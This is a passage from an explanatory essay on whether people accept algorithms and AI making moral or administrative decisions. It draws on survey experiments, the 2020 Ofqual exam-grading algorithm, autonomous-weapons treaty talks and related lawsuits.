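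Participants thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives. The stories gave them reason to think so, since they said that executives' pay depended on profits. Because the experiments compared an AI with a person who had a reason to cheat, they don't show that people prefer an AI to an independent inspector. In a further experiment, the researchers told some participants that the checker had put profit before ethics in the past, expecting this to close the gap. The AI's small advantage stayed about the same, so perceived motives may not be the only explanation for it.

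In the last study, 302 Americans compared people and AI directly, on a scale where 0 meant that a person would produce more ethical results and 100 meant that an AI would. The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for deciding what the moral rules should be. Participants were clearly more open to AI as a checker than as a rule-maker, but they did not prefer it to a person in either role.

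Like Moor, these participants were more willing to let machines apply values than set them. However, the contractor's definition of income shows how hard it is to separate the two.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a researcher's 2026 account of two experiments, covers a grey-area case in which an employee refuses to help a colleague who has repeatedly behaved selfishly. Most people won't call the refusal either good or bad. In the first experiment, a human or AI manager judged the refusal, and participants accepted both managers' judgements about equally. In the second, participants saw the two managers disagree. They favoured the AI only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it, and they showed no matching preference for the human when the positions were reversed. The account gives no sample sizes, so a small preference could have gone undetected in the first experiment.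 Still, the result does not suggest that people feel strongly about whether a human or an AI should judge a case they find hard themselves.

*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports a survey about computer help for judges in Kenya, where courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases. The 2,246 respondents were representative of the country by age, gender and region. In one story, which resembles Hart's example of vehicles in the park, a rule forbids riding a bodaboda (a bicycle or motorcycle taxi) inside a shopping mall, and Martin rides his in to stop a violent attack. A court decides whether he broke the rule, using research by either a legal researcher or a "special computer program".

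On average, people rated the legitimacy of the decisions at 3.49 out of 5 when the computer helped and 3.51 when the researcher did. They cared more about how the court read the rule, giving 3.59 to decisions that followed the rule's purpose and 3.40 to those that followed its wording, though in Martin's case they preferred the wording. The survey is good evidence that Kenyans do not mind a judge using a computer for research. It did not cover a computer replacing the judge, which, according to the paper, people would probably find harder to accept.

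### Which disputes people would hand over

Fujita and Watamura's (2026) study, *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, is closer to an opinion poll on particular decisions. They asked 1,384 people from a nationally representative Japanese panel whether an AI or a human should judge each of 46 disputes, on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 4 (definitely human). The scale had no neutral answer, and an even split would average 2.5.

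| Dispute | Average |
|---|---|
| Drivers ran a red light and crashed | 2.46 |
| Goods bought online never arrived | 2.54 |
| An official took a bribe | 2.76 |
| Someone stole a neighbour's valuables | 2.94 |
| Someone was violent towards their child | 3.03 |
| A married couple filed for divorce | 3.06 |

People most wanted a human for family conflicts and violence, and were more open to AI for disputes about rules and procedures. But the ratings spanned only 0.6 of a point, and the car crash was the only case on the AI side of the midpoint, by a very small margin. In a second study of 596 people, participants' expectations of AI predicted their answers better than any other factor measured, and explained about a quarter of the variation. A benefit office might therefore change more minds by showing that its software works than by carefully choosing which cases the software handles.

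Evidence on criminal sentencing is mixed. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people thought a human judge's procedure was fairer than a robot's in a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a sentencing decision. It also cites a study in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions more useful than human experts' decisions in important judicial matters. In its own two experiments, each with about 1,700 Japanese participants, people acted as jurors in murder trials where a judge and an AI recommended different sentences. According to *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, mitigating circumstances changed the sentences people gave, but whether a recommendation came from the judge or the AI made no significant difference.

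The Kenyan paper cites growing evidence that people prefer a human to make hiring and university admissions decisions. Doctors seem to feel similarly about their own work. Laakasuo and colleagues describe interviews with 30 physicians who wanted AI to do the administrative work and leave the final decisions to them.

People's politics also affect what they accept. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, gave 804 people stories in which an AI found statistical signs of possible prejudice, on issues such as LGBTQ+ rights. Participants' trust in the verdict depended on whether it fitted their moral and political values, as well as on their general opinion of AI. Some apparent support for automated decisions may therefore be support for the result.

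Asking people generally whether AI worries them cannot capture these differences. Someone could want AI companies to slow down and still be happy for software to rule on a traffic accident.

### Judging from outside

People who read a vignette are judging a decision that somebody else has to make. They don't have to worry about it or take the blame if it goes wrong, so they have little reason to want a machine to make it. A machine may also leave them with nobody to hold responsible.

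People who have to make the decision themselves may see things differently. Hüholt and Szech's participants were more willing to pass a donation choice to an AI than to another person. In the games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, players delegated between 24% and 55% of their decisions to an AI, depending on the game and on whether others could tell. Delegating also spared them from writing a justification. But Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people show less trust, fairness and cooperation when they know an AI is deciding for the other player, yet often use one themselves when others can't be sure they are doing so.

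This contrast has limits. The players were dividing money, not turning off life support, and most of Hüholt and Szech's participants kept the decision. The physicians, who carry heavier burdens than any of them, wanted to make the final decision themselves. So having to decide can make people more tempted to delegate to a machine, but it doesn't always make them willing to do it.

The cleaner has to live with the decision, unlike an onlooker or the person making it. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes an experiment in which a person or an AI redistributed earnings between two players. People preferred the AI to decide, but were happier with human decisions. The cleaner might likewise choose software because she expects it to treat everyone alike, then regret it when her March payment stops.

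## Protests, lawsuits and laws: when delegation provokes a backlash

People can approve of a system in advance and turn against it once it affects them. In April 2020, after the government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, consulted the public on using statistics to award that summer's grades. According to Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor (*Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*), 89% of respondents supported its aims for the statistics. In August students protested against the results, and Ofqual dropped the system four days after the first grades came out.

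### How England graded students without exams

English students usually take A levels at 18, and universities choose applicants largely by their grades. In 2020 Ofqual asked teachers to state the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and to rank the students. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, according to the summary of Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years. He also wanted grades to mean the same at every school, but some schools had been much more generous than others.

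Ofqual therefore predicted the spread of grades for each subject at each school and handed the grades out in rank order. In its full report, Ofqual works through the example of a school with 35 students in one subject. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's students had got a B or better. The 2020 group had done better in their GCSEs, the exams students take at 16, and national patterns suggested that this should raise the figure by 5.4 percentage points. The formula gave this adjustment a weight of 0.89, because Ofqual could match only 31 of the 35 students to earlier results:

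42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5%

That is 16.6 students out of 35, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking got a B or better. The same calculation gave 96.9% for an E (the lowest pass) or better, which is 34 students, so the student ranked 35th failed. A final national adjustment could still move students who were close to a boundary, but nobody looked at their work.

In a class of this size, the teacher's proposed grades did not affect the results. Even if the teacher had proposed a C for the last student, that student would still have failed. Her own GCSE results did not determine her grade either, because Ofqual used them only to predict results for the whole group.

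Very small classes were an exception, because a few past results don't reliably predict how the next few students will do. Ofqual used the teachers' grades where a school had fewer than about five students in a subject, and combined the two methods where it had between five and fifteen. This especially helped private schools. Taylor says Ofqual knew this but could not fix it. He adds that the statistics still left private schools with less of an advantage than the teachers' grades alone would have.

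*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) compared calculated grades with teachers' grades for 246,110 A-level students. The calculated grade was lower in 39% of entries and higher in just over 2%. About 168,000 students had at least one grade lowered, and about 25,000 lost three or more grades in total across their subjects.

### Right for the country, wrong for the student

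Taylor illustrated the problem to MPs with an example recorded in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them will have a bad day and get a B. Ofqual's method in effect used teachers' rankings to choose which 200 students got a B.

If the rankings cannot tell these students apart, 160 of the 200 chosen would in fact have got their A. Another 160 of the 800 who received an A would have missed it. The method therefore awards exactly the right number of As and gets 320 individual students wrong. Giving everyone an A would get only 200 students wrong, but it would inflate the grades. This also means that the teachers' high grades were not just wishful thinking, since a teacher asked for each student's most likely grade should have answered "A" 1,000 times.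 (Ofqual's interviews suggest that many teachers were also imagining a good day.)

In *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, the committee's chair, Halfon (2020), put the model's accuracy at about 60% across all subjects. Ofqual found that ordinary examiners agree with the senior examiner's grade about as often as the model predicted the right one. However, this comparison makes the model look better than it was, because it assumes that every school ranked its students correctly.

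Many people also believed that the system disadvantaged poor students. Halfon told Ofqual that moderation had lowered results at grade C and above by 10.4% for students from poorer backgrounds and 8.3% for those from richer ones. Ofqual replied that the final grade is what counts, and that the gaps between groups were much the same as in earlier years. After adjusting for school and subject, Noden and colleagues also found no sign that poorer students were more likely to lose three grades. But adjusting for school removes much of the school's effect on grades, which is what bright students at schools with weak past results were complaining about.

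### Why nobody could hear an exception

Taylor estimates that about 0.2% of grades were anomalous because a bright student attended a school that had historically done badly. That would be about 900 of the roughly 457,000 A-level entries. Ofqual knew about the problem before results day but could not tell which students deserved a better grade unless a person reviewed each case. It relied on appeals to correct these grades.

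The appeals process was poorly suited to correcting individual students' grades. According to the Department for Education's (2025) evidence to the Covid inquiry, Williamson had asked in March for a process that checked whether exam boards had used the right data and applied the method correctly, without reopening teachers' judgements of individual students. In June, Ofqual (2020) said students could not challenge their teacher's grade or their place in the ranking because nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge, and because moving one student up would push down another, who would then need an appeal too.

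Both reasons have some force. The second shows how this differed from a benefit claim, where an office can pay the cleaner without stopping anyone else's payment. When a system gives out a fixed number of good results, each exception made for one person takes a good result from another. Ofqual could have avoided this by letting successful appeals add to the total. National results would have been slightly higher, but with 900 students involved, that would have been a minor drawback.

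Students unhappy with their grades could sit an exam in the autumn, but most university courses would have begun by then. Taylor accepts that the timing removed this option in practice for many of them.

### Four days in August

Jon Coles, a former senior official in the education department, says he warned Williamson that the system would treat hundreds of thousands of young people unfairly. Tes reports that Coles told the Covid inquiry Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson told the inquiry he did not recall saying this.

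Scotland dropped its own calculated grades shortly before England's results were due. Williamson responded by promising that students could use a higher mark from a mock exam, although schools ran these practice exams in very different ways. The A-level results came out on Thursday 13 August, and The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer* describes the protests and public outcry that followed. On Saturday afternoon, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams. Williamson's office had approved the rules, but he phoned that evening to object, and Ofqual took them down at about 11pm. On Monday, Ofqual announced that every student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

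The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" (Dickens, *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable*). But Ofqual's staff had chosen every part of the formula to carry out a minister's instruction, and by Taylor's account it worked as they intended. Blaming the algorithm is the kind of excuse that Moor worried about in 1979. Sally Collier, the chief regulator, resigned. Williamson stayed, and Halfon's committee complained that the lines of accountability between him and Ofqual were blurred.

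Taylor thinks no algorithm could have succeeded, because the public will not trust grades that students had no chance to influence in a fair test. The four nations of the United Kingdom used different models and all withdrew them, which supports him. But the teachers' grades that replaced the models' grades did not come from a test either. No student's grade could fall because of the change, so we cannot tell from it whether the protesters objected to a formula or to a lower grade. They would probably also have been angry with a committee of examiners who marked down 39% of entries without reading any work.

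The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* is more hopeful than Taylor. It criticises the regulators for doing little human checking of individual results before releasing them, and for saying too little about the models' limits. Checking the most extreme cases would have been easy and might have spared some students. But it could not have helped most of the 168,000, because their grades had dropped by a single step, which looked normal.

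The protests affected later policy too. In January 2021, after cancelling exams again, Williamson told Parliament that the government would trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid useful statistical models for fear of a similar reaction.

### Refusing to let a machine kill

Unlike the students, who objected to results they had already received, opponents of autonomous weapons object to using them at all. Many would object even if the weapons worked well. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue, for example, that a machine cannot respect the value of the life it takes.

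Campaigners usually combine this with worries about mistakes. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. Better engineering might reduce the first three, but it would not settle who is accountable for a death when no person chose the target.

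Telling civilians from combatants involves several of the difficulties in the cleaner's case. Suppose a drone's camera shows a man digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and the drone doesn't have enough information to tell which. In other cases the rule itself is unclear. The laws of war protect civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers disagree about whether driving a lorry of ammunition towards the front counts. A fighter who is trying to surrender is also protected, but he may have no way to show a machine that he means it.

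Defenders reply that soldiers get these cases wrong too, often because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. But cheap machines may attack far more often. With the error rates in Danaher's example, 20% for the soldier and 5% for the machine, a hundred attacks by soldiers would hit 20 wrong targets, while a thousand by machines would hit 50. So a lower error rate would protect civilians only if armies did not use the machines to launch many more attacks.

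Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. The treaty's members then met in Geneva and agreed on 21 November that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

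The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding, but the experts will make a recommendation on that. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The members also still have to decide which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. The agreement does not stop armies from using autonomous weapons in the meantime.

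About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions in the talks need consensus, so a single member can block them. Opponents of these weapons still have no new treaty, although most of the world's governments support them. English students got their way in four days because one government could reissue their grades.

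### Opposition in 2025 and 2026

Much recent anger about AI has nothing to do with delegated decisions. Someone may march against a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills, or support a strike because they fear losing their job, yet be content for software to assess their taxes. Counting such protests as opposition to machines making moral decisions would greatly overstate that opposition.

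Opposition to the decisions themselves has mostly gone through courts and legislatures, as with the lawsuits and state laws over American health insurance. In hiring, job applicant Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for over 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Mobley's complaint is about unfair treatment, so he might not object to fair software.

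The most prominent dispute about principle began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon, its customer, for assurances that the American military would not use Anthropic's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, writes that technology companies, researchers and theologians supported Anthropic. He sees the case as a fight over who decides what is right when an army uses AI, and argues that the decision should not be left to technology executives. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

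These are real conflicts about authority, but they don't amount to a revolt. They involve a few plaintiffs, lawmakers and organisations, and none has drawn crowds like those of August 2020.

### Decisions that few people protest about

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists screening job applicants and approving loans among the things AI systems already do with very little human involvement. Lenders have used computerised credit scores for decades. People do object to them, as the European court cases about SCHUFA and the Austrian phone contract show, but usually one at a time. A borrower who is turned down doesn't know who else was, and she can try another lender.

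Governments have also extended automation without much trouble. Germany's fully automated tax assessments and Britain's looser rules on automated decisions have apparently caused no public outcry on the scale of the one over exams. Most taxpayers can check the sum, and a German who thinks her case is unusual can have an official look at it. The British change is too recent to judge, since few people will notice it until a decision goes against them.

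Ordinary exam grades are the most useful comparison, because they involve the same regulator and the same kind of student. Every year exam boards use statistics about students' earlier results to suggest how many marks an A should require. Senior examiners then look at some of the papers and recommend the boundary. A student one mark short of an A may therefore miss it partly because of a statistical prediction about her whole year group. The Office for Statistics Regulation points out that few people understand this process but that the public has confidence in it. Unlike the student ranked 35th in 2020, the student who narrowly misses an A has sat an exam and can ask for somebody to check the marking.

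A lack of protest does not prove that people consent to a system or that it is fair. Hardly anyone knew about the older Australian practice of spreading pay across fortnights, so there were hardly any complaints.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Visible victims | Numbers hit at once | Chance of appeal | Who answered for it | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English grades, 2020 | Yes, on results day | About 168,000 A-level students | Only over data and procedure | The chief regulator resigned; others disputed the blame | Protests, and reversal in four days |
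| Robodebt | Yes, within months | Up to 20,000 notices a week | Yes, but officials ignored the rulings | Very few people, years later | Press outcry and lawsuits |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Only slowly | Families spread over many years | Yes, but the highest court sided with the office | The government resigned | Inquiries and compensation |
| American nursing-home care | Some, through the press | One patient at a time | Yes, but few people use it | The insurer denies the claims | Lawsuits and state laws |
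| Autonomous weapons | Few whom the public could name | Possibly many in future | None for the dead | Unsettled | Campaigns and treaty talks |
| Credit scores | Seldom | One borrower at a time | Varies, but there are other lenders | Lenders and agencies point to each other | Some lawsuits, few protests |
| Ordinary exam grades | Hard to identify | A whole year group | A check of the marking | Exam boards and Ofqual | Little protest |

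Affecting many people at once does not seem to be enough to start a revolt. Ordinary grade boundaries affect a whole year group on one morning, as the 2020 formula did, and students accept them. In 2020, though, each student could compare her result with a better grade from her own teachers, and could find thousands of others in the same position that day. A benefit claimant whose payment stops has no better decision to compare it with and cannot find so many others affected at the same time.

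The right to appeal makes less difference than one might expect, perhaps because it can exist formally without helping anyone. Victims of Robodebt and the Dutch parents could both appeal. Having somebody take the blame doesn't seem to calm people much either. Collier resigned after Ofqual had already changed the grades, and the Dutch government resigned after years of harm, so both resignations were part of the backlash and came too late to prevent it.

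Autonomous weapons are an exception to the pattern. Campaigners organised against them long before there were many victims, presumably because a death cannot be reversed on appeal. Where the possible harm is that serious, people may object to the delegation itself.

Seven chosen cases cannot prove what causes a backlash. Most of them are well documented only because people were angry, and failures that draw no protest rarely lead to an inquiry. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number of people affected from that of a bad appeals process. The four British exam systems are not four independent tests either, because students in England had just watched Scotland back down. A proper study would list all the automated systems that governments introduced in a given year, record who could appeal and how many people each one affected, and only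 then find out which led to protests.
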